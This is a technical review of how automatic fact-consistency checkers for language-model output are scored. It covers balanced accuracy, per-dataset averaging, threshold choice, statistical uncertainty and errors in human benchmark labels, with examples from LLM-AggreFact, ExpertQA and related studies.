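½ × (TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP))

TP is the number of supported claims that the checker accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims that the checker rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. The checker that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (501/501 + 0/57), or 50%.

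*GauntletScore* compared its system, which combines three models, with two of those models working alone. The counts in the table follow from the paper's percentages:

| Checker | Supported accepted (of 501) | Unsupported rejected (of 57) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 501 | 0 | 89.8% | 50.0% |
| Second model alone | 492 | 19 | 91.6% | 65.8% |
| First model alone | 488 | 21 | 91.2% | 67.1% |
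| Combined system | 476 | 33 | 91.2% | 76.5% |

The combined system caught 12 more unsupported summaries than the first model but wrongly rejected 12 more supported ones, so their accuracy is identical. Its balanced accuracy is 9 points higher because that measure gives one unsupported summary here as much weight as about nine supported ones. The second model has the highest accuracy in the table, although it caught the fewest unsupported summaries of the three real checkers.

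### How the measure spread

Before SummaC, researchers had no common way to score checkers. Laban and colleagues found three approaches among their six datasets. CoGenSumm tested whether a checker ranked a good summary above a bad one of the same article, but most datasets don't have such pairs. XSumFaith, SummEval and FRANK reported correlations with human ratings, which need no threshold but are an unusual choice for yes-or-no labels. FactCC used F1 and balanced accuracy.

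Laban and colleagues chose balanced accuracy because the share of supported summaries varied so much between datasets, and because balanced accuracy is nearly as easy to interpret as ordinary accuracy. AggreFact and *MiniCheck* followed them, and the leaderboard uses it too.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) later gave a more theoretical argument in *Balanced Accuracy*. They asked which measure is best for choosing a checker to compare how often different models misbehave. Suppose a checker flags a share c of unsupported claims and a share f of supported ones. If a share x of a model's claims is unsupported, the checker flags a share cx + f(1 − x) of the model's claims. If x differs by d between two models, the flagged shares differ by (c − f)d. The quantity c − f is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so the two measures rank checkers in the same order.

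The combined system in the table flags 58% of unsupported summaries and 5% of supported ones, which gives a J of 0.53. If one summariser made errors in 20% of its summaries and another in 10%, the system would flag 15.6% and 10.3% of their summaries, so the real gap of 10 points would appear to be about 5. A checker with a higher J would shrink the gap less.

This calculation assumes that the checker is equally reliable on both summarisers, which may not be true. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured c and f for a checker on one model's RAGTruth responses and used them to correct the checker's estimates of the other five models' error rates. The correction made the estimates worse on three of the four parts of RAGTruth, partly because some models made too few errors to give good measurements of c and f.

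### Why each dataset has the same weight

The original ten datasets have 12,949 test items. If these were pooled, ExpertQA would carry 29% of the weight and WiCE 3%, whereas averaging the datasets' scores gives each 10%. The imbalance would be worse now, because RAGTruth makes up 56% of the current 29,320 test items.

Pooling the datasets would also bring back the problem that balanced accuracy is meant to solve. Without reading any claims, a program could reject everything from REVEAL, FactCheck-GPT and WiCE, where most claims are unsupported, and accept everything else. Its balanced accuracy would be 50% on each of the ten datasets but 71% on the pool, where it would reject 2,747 of the 5,219 unsupported claims and accept 6,843 of the 7,730 supported ones. A real checker could get some of this benefit by accident, for example by being stricter with short passages, which are typical of REVEAL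 and FactCheck-GPT.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports a test of Jev, a commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability without writing any text, on 45 claims from each of the eleven datasets. Jev's balanced accuracy was 79.3% on the pooled claims and 73.3% when averaged over datasets. Because each dataset contributed the same number of claims, the difference comes entirely from their different mixes of labels.

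Equal weights can give a few items in a small dataset a disproportionate effect on the overall average. Misjudging one unsupported summary in AggreFact-CNN changes the average by 0.08 points, as much as misjudging about 265 supported sentences in RAGTruth. In November 2026 the *GauntletScore* system led the best published average by only 0.06 points, so missing one more unsupported summary in AggreFact-CNN would have put it behind.

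What counts as one dataset is also partly arbitrary. AggreFact and TofuEval count as two each, so they supply four of the eleven scores. RAGTruth counts as one, even though it covers three tasks. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a self-hosted AI system for research groups, tested a small *MiniCheck* model on 120 RAGTruth responses. The model's AUROC was 0.95 for question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 for the other two tasks. Godbole and Jia split RAGTruth into four parts for their analysis, which gave them 14 datasets.

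### Rankings differ between datasets

In *MiniCheck*'s tests, GPT-4 had the highest average but the best score on only three of the ten datasets. Four other checkers led on the other seven. GPT-4 beat MiniCheck-FT5, the best of the *MiniCheck* models, on six datasets and lost to it on four, with results ranging from 8 points ahead on WiCE to 7 points behind on ClaimVerify. Someone who tested only on ClaimVerify would have ranked QAFactEval above GPT-4 (73.2% to 67.6%), although QAFactEval's average was 9 points lower.

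The best checker also differs between the two halves of AggreFact. When Tang and colleagues used one threshold for each checker, QuestEval, a question-answering method, was the best on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, with 70.2%. On the newest XSum summaries, it scored 59.5% and DAE led with 70.2%. *FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a checker that splits summaries into atomic facts. It had the best average over the two halves, 71.0%, but DAE remained slightly ahead on XSum. DAE's training data included human labels from XSumFaith, which probably helped it there.

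### Choosing a threshold

Balanced accuracy needs a yes or no for each claim, so a checker that returns a score also needs a threshold. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using its development data. This usually raises balanced accuracy, but it requires labelled examples from the same source as the test data.

The best threshold can vary a lot between datasets. In AggreFact, every checker that needed a threshold had a higher best threshold on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum. XSum summaries reword the article so heavily that even correct ones often get low scores, and a threshold that suits CNN/DailyMail would reject many of them.

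On the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, SummaC-Conv was the best of the five trained checkers, at 70.3%, when each dataset had its own threshold. With a single threshold, it was the worst, at 61.0%, while QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2%. QuestEval may have improved because some of AggreFact's datasets are too small for a threshold chosen on the development data to suit the test data reliably. The two sets of results also seem to combine the datasets differently.

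*MiniCheck* fixes the threshold at the midpoint of each checker's scale, because its aim is a checker that works on new kinds of text without further adjustment. The paper also reports results with tuned thresholds (average balanced accuracy, in %):

| Checker | Tuned for each dataset | Fixed at the midpoint | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 71.3 | 62.1 | 9.2 |
| QAFactEval | 69.4 | 66.5 | 2.9 |
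| SummaC-ZS | 70.4 | 67.9 | 2.5 |
| AlignScore | 72.2 | 70.4 | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 0.4 |

(SummaC-Conv's published scores on the ten datasets actually average 70.6 and 61.0, so its drop may be nearer 10 points.)

SummaC-Conv scores higher than QAFactEval and SummaC-ZS with tuned thresholds, but lower than both with a fixed threshold at the midpoint. On FactCheck-GPT, it scored 53.4% with the fixed threshold, close to guessing, and 74.3% with a tuned one. It could evidently tell many supported facts from unsupported ones, but the midpoint was a poor threshold for doing so. The tuned results are more useful to developers who can label some examples first, and the fixed-threshold results to those who can't.

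The choice of threshold seems to matter less for many prompted language models, because their stated confidence tends to take only a few values. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, found that replacing the default threshold with the best one raised F1 by less than 0.35 points for seven of eight models. The eighth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained 8.2 points, but its false-positive rate rose to 34%.

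The threshold with the best balanced accuracy can be a poor choice for estimating how often a model makes errors. Godbole and Jia tested this on the four parts of RAGTruth with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to the *MiniCheck* models. With the default threshold, its estimates of models' error rates were off by 3 to 15 points on average. Tuning the threshold for balanced accuracy widened the gap to between 10 and 20 points, while tuning it to match the known error rate of one model narrowed the gap to between 2 and 6 points for the others. When few claims are unsupported, balanced accuracy can favour a threshold that raises many false alarms to catch a few more errors, and the false alarms inflate the estimate.

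### How large a difference is meaningful?

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Suppose a checker is right about a share p of the n supported claims and a share q of the m unsupported ones. The standard error of its balanced accuracy is then approximately:

½ × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

With 501 supported and 57 unsupported summaries and 70% correct in each class, the standard error of balanced accuracy is 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6.3 points either way. *GauntletScore* reports a similar interval for its own score on AggreFact-CNN, from 69.8% to 83.0%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 57 unsupported summaries. Adding any number of supported summaries would narrow the interval only to 5.9 points either way. On ExpertQA, which has 731 unsupported claims, the same checker's interval would be about 2 points either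 way.

Some published intervals look too narrow. Tang and colleagues give DAE's score on the newest XSum summaries as 70.2%, plus or minus 2.3 points. The formula above gives a margin of at least about 3 points either way, however the errors are divided between the classes.

These intervals are for one checker at a time. For comparing two, it is better to use their verdicts on the same claims, since a claim that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The usual method is a paired bootstrap:

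1. Draw claims at random from a dataset until the sample is as large as the original. The same claim can come up more than once.
2. Calculate both checkers' balanced accuracy on this sample.
3. Do the same for the other datasets, average each checker's scores, and record the difference.
4. Repeat 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of claims alone. The combined system in *GauntletScore* beat its first model by 1.66 points, with an interval from 0.80 to 2.53. Without AggreFact-CNN, the lead fell to 0.90 points, but the interval (0.14 to 1.66) still excluded zero. *GauntletScore* could not run a paired test against leaderboard rivals because it used only their published scores. It notes that the best rival's average falls within the interval around the combined system's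 average.

Pairing doesn't help much when the classes are small. Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a general language model that cost 187 times as much to run. Astra was 0.56 points ahead, but the interval ran from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 in Jev's. The sample had only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth, and changing the verdict on one of them would move the average by 1.1 points, about twice Astra's lead.

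The bootstrap also leaves out some kinds of uncertainty, such as the fact that a model can give different answers on different runs. Jev scored 0.8 points lower in an earlier run on the same claims than in the later one, a bigger difference than the one between Jev and Astra.

The average also depends on which datasets are included. GPT-4 was about 0.6 points ahead of MiniCheck-FT5 on average, but its lead varied widely between datasets. If the ten datasets were a random sample of the texts that people want to check, the 95% interval for the average lead would run from about −3 to +4 points. They aren't a random sample, so the interval is only a rough guide, but it suggests that neither checker could be relied on to be the more accurate one on a new kind of text.

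When many checkers are compared, some will also appear better than others by chance. At the usual 5% significance level, this happens in about one in 20 comparisons between equally good checkers. Laban and colleagues corrected for this by using a stricter level when they ran several tests on one dataset.

### Same score, different errors

Checkers with similar balanced accuracy can make very different errors, as AlignScore and GPT-4 did on TofuEval. On ExpertQA, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy, but with those two rates nearly swapped. The two checkers also flagged different claims. On 9 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than 65% of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

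Jev and Astra differ in the same way. Of the 198 unsupported claims in the sample, Jev accepted 46 and Astra 28. This gap is statistically clear, even though the gap in their balanced accuracy isn't. A company that chose Jev because the overall scores were nearly equal would save a lot of money but let through over 60% more unsupported claims.

Godbole and Jia recommend reporting both rates, at least for checkers with similar balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues prefer a single number, since two rates often don't produce a ranking because one checker may be better on the first and worse on the second. A reader can follow both suggestions by using balanced accuracy to pick a few checkers and then the two rates to choose between them.

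### When errors are rare

Balanced accuracy also doesn't reflect how common unsupported claims are in practice. Suppose 5% of a system's claims are unsupported, and a checker correctly classifies 75% of the supported claims and 75% of the unsupported ones. Of 10,000 claims, it would correctly flag 375 of the 500 unsupported ones and wrongly flag 2,375 of the 9,500 supported ones, so only about 14% of its flags would be right.

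Other checkers with the same balanced accuracy could be much better or worse in this respect:

| Unsupported caught | Supported accepted | Balanced accuracy | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 54% | 75% | 480 | 4,370 | 10% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 375 | 2,375 | 14% |
| 54% | 96% | 75% | 270 | 380 | 42% |

A 5% error rate is realistic for good models. According to *GauntletScore*, the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard in October 2026. A summary usually contains several claims, so the rate per claim was probably lower.

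Balanced accuracy has the benefit of leaving out the error rate, which isn't a property of the checker. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, the 75% checker's flags would be right 12% of the time for GPT-4, which rarely made errors, and 76% of the time for Llama-2-7B, which made them in about half of its answers, even though the checker is equally good in both cases. Anyone who knows a checker's two rates can do this calculation for their own error rate, but balanced accuracy alone isn't enough.

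Balanced accuracy also implies a judgement about how much each kind of mistake matters. With 500 unsupported and 9,500 supported claims, missing one unsupported claim lowers the score as much as wrongly flagging 19 supported ones. That weight may be reasonable for medical summaries, but it seems too high for a tool that interrupts a writer at every flag.

Collot and colleagues describe two checkers whose ranking depends on this judgement. In a set of 1,000 items with 83 violations, the first checker caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and the second caught 47 with 69 false alarms. The first has the better balanced accuracy (81% against 75%), and the paper calls it the correct choice. It is correct for comparing how often models misbehave, which is the paper's purpose. Someone who has to review every flag might prefer the second, because the first raised four extra false alarms for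 each extra violation it caught.

### Other measures

The choice of measure can change which checker wins. Do Rosario and Atef scored the same verdicts in five ways:

| Measure | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Balanced accuracy, pooled | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.582 | 0.581 |

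The Matthews correlation measures how well the verdicts agree with the labels, on a scale from −1 to 1. None of the gaps is large. Jev leads on accuracy because it accepts more claims than Astra, and 60% of the claims in the sample were supported.

F1 is useful when one class matters most, such as unsupported claims in RAGTruth. But it doesn't count correct verdicts on the other class, and a high share of unsupported claims can inflate it, as on RAGTruth's data-to-text task. Macro-F1 covers both classes but also depends on how common each class is.

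AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of claims in each class. *TRUE* recommends it over correlations, and *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark that pairs correct summaries with faulty versions, uses it instead of balanced accuracy to avoid choosing a threshold. But anyone who deploys a checker has to choose one. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) uses *TRUE*'s datasets to argue that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good accuracy once a threshold is set. AUROC also requires a score for each claim, which some models don't provide. Astra's provider, for example, doesn't release the probabilities behind its answers.

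Precision at a fixed recall suits users who know what share of errors they need to catch. They set each checker's threshold so that it catches, say, 90% of unsupported claims, then compare what share of its flags are right. Suppose that at this setting one checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims and another 20%. If 5% of claims are unsupported, 32% of the first checker's flags are right and 19% of the second's. If half are unsupported, the figures are 90% and 82%. Comparing the false-alarm rates directly avoids this dependence on how common unsupported claims are. Both comparisons need many unsupported examples. In AggreFact-CNN, catching 90% means missing at most five unsupported summaries, so a few difficult ones would determine the threshold.

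Papers also differ in which class they call "positive". Laban and colleagues call supported summaries positive, and *GauntletScore* and Godbole and Jia likewise count an accepted supported claim as a true positive. RAGTruth's precision and recall treat unsupported responses as positive, and Collot and colleagues use the word for the behaviour a checker is meant to detect. A "false positive" can therefore be a missed error in one paper and a false alarm in another.

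Balanced accuracy and AUROC don't depend on which class is treated as positive, but precision, recall and F1 do. On AggreFact-CNN, the combined system in *GauntletScore* has an F1 of 95% if supported summaries are the positive class and 57% if unsupported ones are. A checker that accepts every summary also has an F1 of 95% in the first case, but 0% in the second.

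## How reliable are the human labels?

A checker can lose points for a correct verdict when the human label is wrong. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) looked at summaries where GPT-4 disagreed with AggreFact's labels and found that at least 6% of the benchmark's labels were wrong. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) took a similar approach to *TRUE*'s datasets and found wrong labels in every one it examined. In VitaminC, about 8% of the labels were wrong.

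### Why labels go wrong

Annotators overlook some errors. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, give an example from TofuEval, where a summary refers to Resolution 20-0386 but the transcript has Resolution 21-0386. The annotator accepted the sentence, presumably because the rest of it was right. Careful checking is also slow. When Wang and colleagues tried out the labelling for FactCheck-GPT, a fully focused annotator needed more than four hours for a text of about 400 words, most of it spent collecting evidence.

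Other claims have no clearly correct label. In one of *MiniCheck*'s artificial training examples, the claim is that a woman "lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge". The document mentions only that the couple lived there after the wedding, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether it implies that they also married there. Three of *MiniCheck*'s authors labelled 80 of these examples separately and then agreed on final labels. Each author's original labels matched the final ones only 85% to 88% of the time on average, even though the three had designed the task.

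Labels can also conflict because datasets follow different rules. Suppose an article refers to two footballers as Platt and Thomson, and a summary calls them Ben Platt and Josh Thomson. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, count each added first name as an error. Seo and colleagues treat a full name that the document doesn't give as a typical case of ambiguity. Even experts who share the same rules can apply them more or less strictly. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, agreement among experts who verified claims was only 0.39 (alpha), mostly because they differed over strictness rather than over the facts. For example, they could reasonably disagree about whether the evidence covered enough states to support a claim about what "most states" think of the UN Security Council.

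### Labels that language models dispute

It would take too long to reread every label, so Seo and colleagues had language models choose which ones to review. They started with 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets and three others, with about equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They had already removed claims that were unclear on their own or copied from the document. The review had three steps:

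1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each claim and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. GPT-4o mini assessed the explanations in three separate roles. It judged whether an explanation covered every important part of the claim, whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 examples (19.7%) passed all three tests.
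3. Two people, from a group of five of the paper's authors, read each of the 344 examples. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

When neither reader found anything debatable, they counted the original label as wrong if both found the reasoning correct, and the model as wrong if both found it incorrect. They counted the remaining examples as ambiguous. The two readers agreed on only 52% of the examples at first, so the team rechecked disagreements that might have been mistakes.

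Of the 1,749 examples, 117 had wrong labels (6.7%), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong on 68. Where there was a clear answer, the model was right more often than the human label, by 117 to 68. In 38% of the ambiguous examples, the main problem was context, such as incomplete information in the document. In 30% it was unclear wording, and in 20% it was background knowledge. For example, one claim called a football team the "Red Devils" where the article had "United". A reader who knows that this is Manchester United's nickname would accept the claim, but another reader might not.

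Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples to make ClearFacts, which has about 1,590 examples. The 159 ambiguous ones, with their original labels, became GrayFacts. The table shows macro-F1 for seven of the nine checkers they ranked. They left out the four models that had helped to find the errors. (The R1 models are versions trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model.)

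| Checker | Before the review | ClearFacts | Change in rank | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 | 11.1 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 81.2 | 6 → 6 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 → 9 | 13.5 |

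All the checkers scored higher on ClearFacts, but by different amounts, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B fell from second place to fifth.

Models score far worse on GrayFacts than they would by guessing. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because datasets label ambiguous claims in different ways. A simpler explanation is that GrayFacts includes only examples whose labels a strong model disagreed with, so similar models are bound to score badly. Models' verdicts on ambiguous claims also depend heavily on the prompt. With instructions alone, o1 accepted 87% of the claims that were ambiguous because of context, but it accepted only 60% when the prompt included nine worked examples.

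The review overturned far more "unsupported" labels than "supported" ones. The table shows how many claims from each LLM-AggreFact dataset were labeled "unsupported" before and after the review. It also gives GPT-4's balanced accuracy (in %) in *MiniCheck*'s 2024 tests, which did not include RAGTruth.

| Dataset | Unsupported before | Unsupported after | Ambiguous | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 | 21 | 12 | 66.7 |
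| ExpertQA | 50 | 29 | 14 | 59.2 |
| TofuEval, interviews | 50 | 31 | 13 | 71.4 |
| TofuEval, meetings | 50 | 33 | 11 | 79.9 |
| ClaimVerify | 50 | 35 | 8 | 67.6 |
| LFQA | 50 | 41 | 10 | 83.1 |
| REVEAL | 50 | 42 | 10 | 87.8 |
| RAGTruth | 50 | 43 | 7 | – |
| WiCE | 50 | 44 | 10 | 80.4 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 50 | 46 | 8 | 79.9 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 50 | 49 | 9 | 76.5 |

GPT-4 averaged 69% on the five datasets that lost the most "unsupported" labels and 82% on the other five it was tested on. This suggests that wrong labels partly explain why some datasets look hard. The comparison is partly circular, though, because the review covered only disputed labels, so more labels could be overturned in datasets where models disagreed with people more often.

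"Unsupported" labels are especially unreliable where errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, and annotators misjudge 5% of both the good and the bad summaries. They would label about 95 summaries as unsupported, which is close to the 10% labeled unsupported in AggreFact-CNN. Half of those labels would be wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the "supported" labels.

Seo and colleagues counted 16% of their examples as wrong or ambiguous, but they warn against applying that figure to the original datasets. They had filtered and rebalanced the data, and nobody reread the other 1,405 examples.

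### Do annotators average?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the opposite mistake, a "supported" label on a summary that contains an error. They suspected that annotators faced with a long text accept a summary if most of it is right, even though they are supposed to reject it for a single unsupported sentence.

To test this, they had five open language models judge each sentence of a summary as 1 (supported) or 0 (unsupported), then combined the verdicts in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, since one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit. For example, verdicts of 1, 1 and 0 have a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

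The models' own mistakes complicate the test. A single wrongly rejected sentence reduces the minimum to 0 but lowers the mean only slightly, so an error-prone model could make strict annotators look lenient. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the test could tolerate mistakes on up to 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, with no effective limit for the other two benchmarks. They then labelled the sentences of 25 summaries per benchmark by hand, and each model's error rate came out below the limit. They also report that the 95% intervals were below the limit, but by their own figures, all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN extend past it.

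The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models. The last two columns cover summaries labeled "supported" that contained a sentence all five models rejected. A person reread up to 25 of these per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Minimum | Mean | Models for which the mean fits better | "Supported" summaries with such a sentence | Rejected sentences confirmed as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
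| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The manual review is more convincing than the correlations. On AggreFact-Other, the reviewer confirmed 22 of the 28 rejected sentences as errors and found the other six unclear. In one overlooked error on AggreFact-CNN, the summary put Barcelona six points ahead, but in the article the manager is six games from winning the title. Overlooked errors this obvious seem to be rare on AggreFact-CNN, where only 15 of the 1,017 summaries met the criterion.

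HaluEval provides the clearest statistical evidence on label reliability, but not on how reliable annotators are, because its labels don't come from averaging annotators' judgments. It treats the published CNN/DailyMail summaries as supported and uses ChatGPT to write the unsupported ones. The 24 confirmed errors show that these labels are unreliable, since some of the published summaries contain stray web text.

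In AggreFact-Other, the problem is instead that many of the sentences are fragments. The dataset consists of claims from the rest of LLM-AggreFact that a program could split into at least two sentences, and 581 of its 644 items come from ExpertQA and RAGTruth. The person who labelled a sample of the resulting sentences found 54% of them unclear. Zhang and colleagues also tested the maximum, which accepts a summary if at least one sentence is supported. For two of the five models, it fitted the labels on AggreFact-Other better than either the mean or the minimum. Annotators are very unlikely to follow that rule, so the fragments have probably distorted the comparison.

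A small gap between the mean and the minimum doesn't show that annotators were strict. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN where 60% of the labels followed the lenient rule, the mean was only 0.03 ahead of the minimum.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the test to single sentences from TofuEval, split into an average of 4.7 smaller claims each. The mean fitted the linguists' labels better for all five models. For 13.9% of the sentences that the linguists accepted, all five models rejected at least one part. A person reread ten of these sentences and confirmed an error in four. One of the four says that a city will provide land for housing, when the transcript reports only a recommendation to approve the terms. If four in ten is typical, about 6% of TofuEval's "supported" labels are wrong, but ten sentences are too few for a firm estimate.

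### A second search for errors

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found many more overlooked errors when they turned an older dataset, DeFacto, into a benchmark called FINAL. DeFacto contains summaries with written explanations of their errors. They took 1,150 summaries labeled "inconsistent" and 500 labeled "consistent", and rewrote the explanations so that each described a single error. About a quarter of the explanations needed no changes, but 27% needed difficult corrections, such as adding a missing error or removing a false one.

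The researchers then had a language model suggest further errors, with instructions to miss as few as possible, and people decided which suggestions were right. The number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 "consistent" summaries, 128 contained an error. The researchers also removed 181 summaries, some "consistent" and some not, because they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right. That left only 284 of the 500 as "consistent".

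One person made each decision, but two people labelled a subset of 150 examples and agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.73. Agreement was higher than in much of AggreFact, possibly because it's easier to judge a specific suggestion than to search a text for errors.

Of the three studies, the one by Seo and colleagues mostly changed "unsupported" labels to "supported", while the other two found errors in text that annotators had accepted. The methods explain at least some of this difference. Zhang and colleagues reread only text labeled "supported", and told their models to reject doubtful sentences. Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked for as many errors as possible. Seo and colleagues used equal numbers of both labels, so their sample contained far more doubtful "unsupported" labels than a random one would. Each study mainly found the kind of mistake it was designed to find, so none of their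 figures estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong overall.

### Why are scores on ExpertQA so low?

Every checker in *MiniCheck*'s 2024 comparison scored between 52% and 60% on ExpertQA, not far above guessing. Newer models have hardly improved. The six systems with the best averages in November 2026, according to *GauntletScore*, score between 59.0% and 60.6% on ExpertQA, but the best score on WiCE rose from 80.4% to 87.1% over the same period.

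*MiniCheck* rules out some simple explanations for the low scores on ExpertQA. The best score was 59.3% when small checkers' thresholds were tuned to the dataset, 59.6% when checkers split the claims into smaller ones, and 60.1% when GPT-4 rewrote the claims to stand alone.

Stronger models usually outperform weaker ones on difficult material, but they don't on ExpertQA, even though its specialist questions are difficult. Scores were also much higher on the ExpertQA claims in ClearFacts, where o1 had a macro-F1 of 83.8 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had 78.8. Those claims were easier, both because their labels had been corrected and because a filter had removed unclear and copied text. The filter kept only 36 claims in a sample of 100 from ExpertQA.

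Wrong labels could explain a large part of the problem. A single expert judged each claim, so there is no figure for agreement between experts. Malaviya and colleagues checked the labels for 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, and agreed with more than 85% of them for most of the properties the experts had rated. But only about 20% of ExpertQA's claims are labelled "unsupported", so mislabelling even a small share of the supported claims can fill much of that class with errors. The table shows what a perfect checker would score if annotators mislabelled supported and unsupported claims equally often. The last column shows how large a true 10-point difference between two checkers would appear.

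| Wrong labels | Perfect checker, 50% labelled unsupported | Perfect checker, 20% labelled unsupported | A 10-point difference, 20% labelled unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 89% | 7.8 points |
| 10% | 90% | 77% | 5.5 points |
| 15% | 85% | 65% | 2.9 points |

If 15% of ExpertQA's labels were wrong, a perfect checker would score only 65%, and good and bad checkers would get similar scores. The published results look roughly like this.

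Random mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though. In this scenario, a perfect checker would still accept nearly 99% of the claims labelled "supported", but the *GauntletScore* system accepted only about 60%. Either checkers are very bad at recognising support in ExpertQA, or the experts accepted many claims that the documents don't fully support.

There is some evidence that the experts accepted claims that their documents didn't fully support. Zhang and colleagues found an accepted claim that names the researcher behind a study of Andalusian Spanish, but the name isn't in the document. Another accepted claim says that a company called Saffron Edge provides cloud services, but the document is about Miami-Dade's own cloud system and never mentions the company. An expert who knows the field may accept a true statement without noticing that it isn't in the document, much as one accepted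 the claim about calcium carbonate.

Checkers don't seem to learn the experts' standard easily. Malaviya and colleagues raised an entailment model's F1 for finding supported claims from 0.53 to 0.86 by training it on part of ExpertQA. But if 80% of the claims are supported, a model that marks every claim as supported has an F1 of about 0.89. The trained model may have learned little more than to mark most claims as supported.

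The evidence attached to the claims may also be a cause. An expert who followed a link could read the whole page, while a checker sees only the text in the dataset. If the two differ, a label that is correct for the page can be wrong for the text. Claims that need two sources are a less likely cause, because LLM-AggreFact joins all the documents for an ExpertQA claim.

*DeepFact* (2026), which introduces a fact-checking agent for research reports, provides further evidence against ExpertQA's labels. Experts re-judged 30 claims on which the agent and ExpertQA disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with the agent on 28. But they could use search engines and language models, so they may have judged whether a claim was true rather than whether the original document supported it. *DeepFact* also found that some of ExpertQA's labelled sentences weren't worth checking, and that many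 disputes were hard to settle because the experts had not recorded their reasons.

The labels, and possibly their mismatch with the stored evidence, seem to explain more of the low scores than difficulty does. It would help to have two or three experts in each field relabel a few hundred of the claims using only the stored text.

### Do the corrections favour language models?

When language models select which labels to review, a wrong label stays in place if the models agree with it. Checkers that make the same mistake are then scored as correct, and a different kind of checker can lose points for a correct answer.

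Seo and colleagues' results are consistent with such a bias but don't prove it. After the review, o1 gained 12.7 points of macro-F1 and Qwen2.5 32B gained 12.3, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B gained only 7.8. The two Claude models gained 10.0 and 11.8 points, although none of the models that found the errors came from Anthropic, so the benefit isn't limited to models from the same companies. But better checkers should gain more from better labels even without such a bias. Llama 3.1 8B, which is a prompted language model like o1, Qwen and Claude but much weaker, gained only 8.2 points.

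The way people review the labels matters too. Seo and colleagues' annotators read a model's argument before deciding, which could have swayed them on borderline claims. They still rejected the model's reasoning outright in 68 of 344 cases, so they did not simply defer to it. In *NewsBench*, a fact-checker reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had rejected but experts had accepted. About 60% of the rejections were correct or at least arguable, and the rest were plain mistakes by the AI judge.

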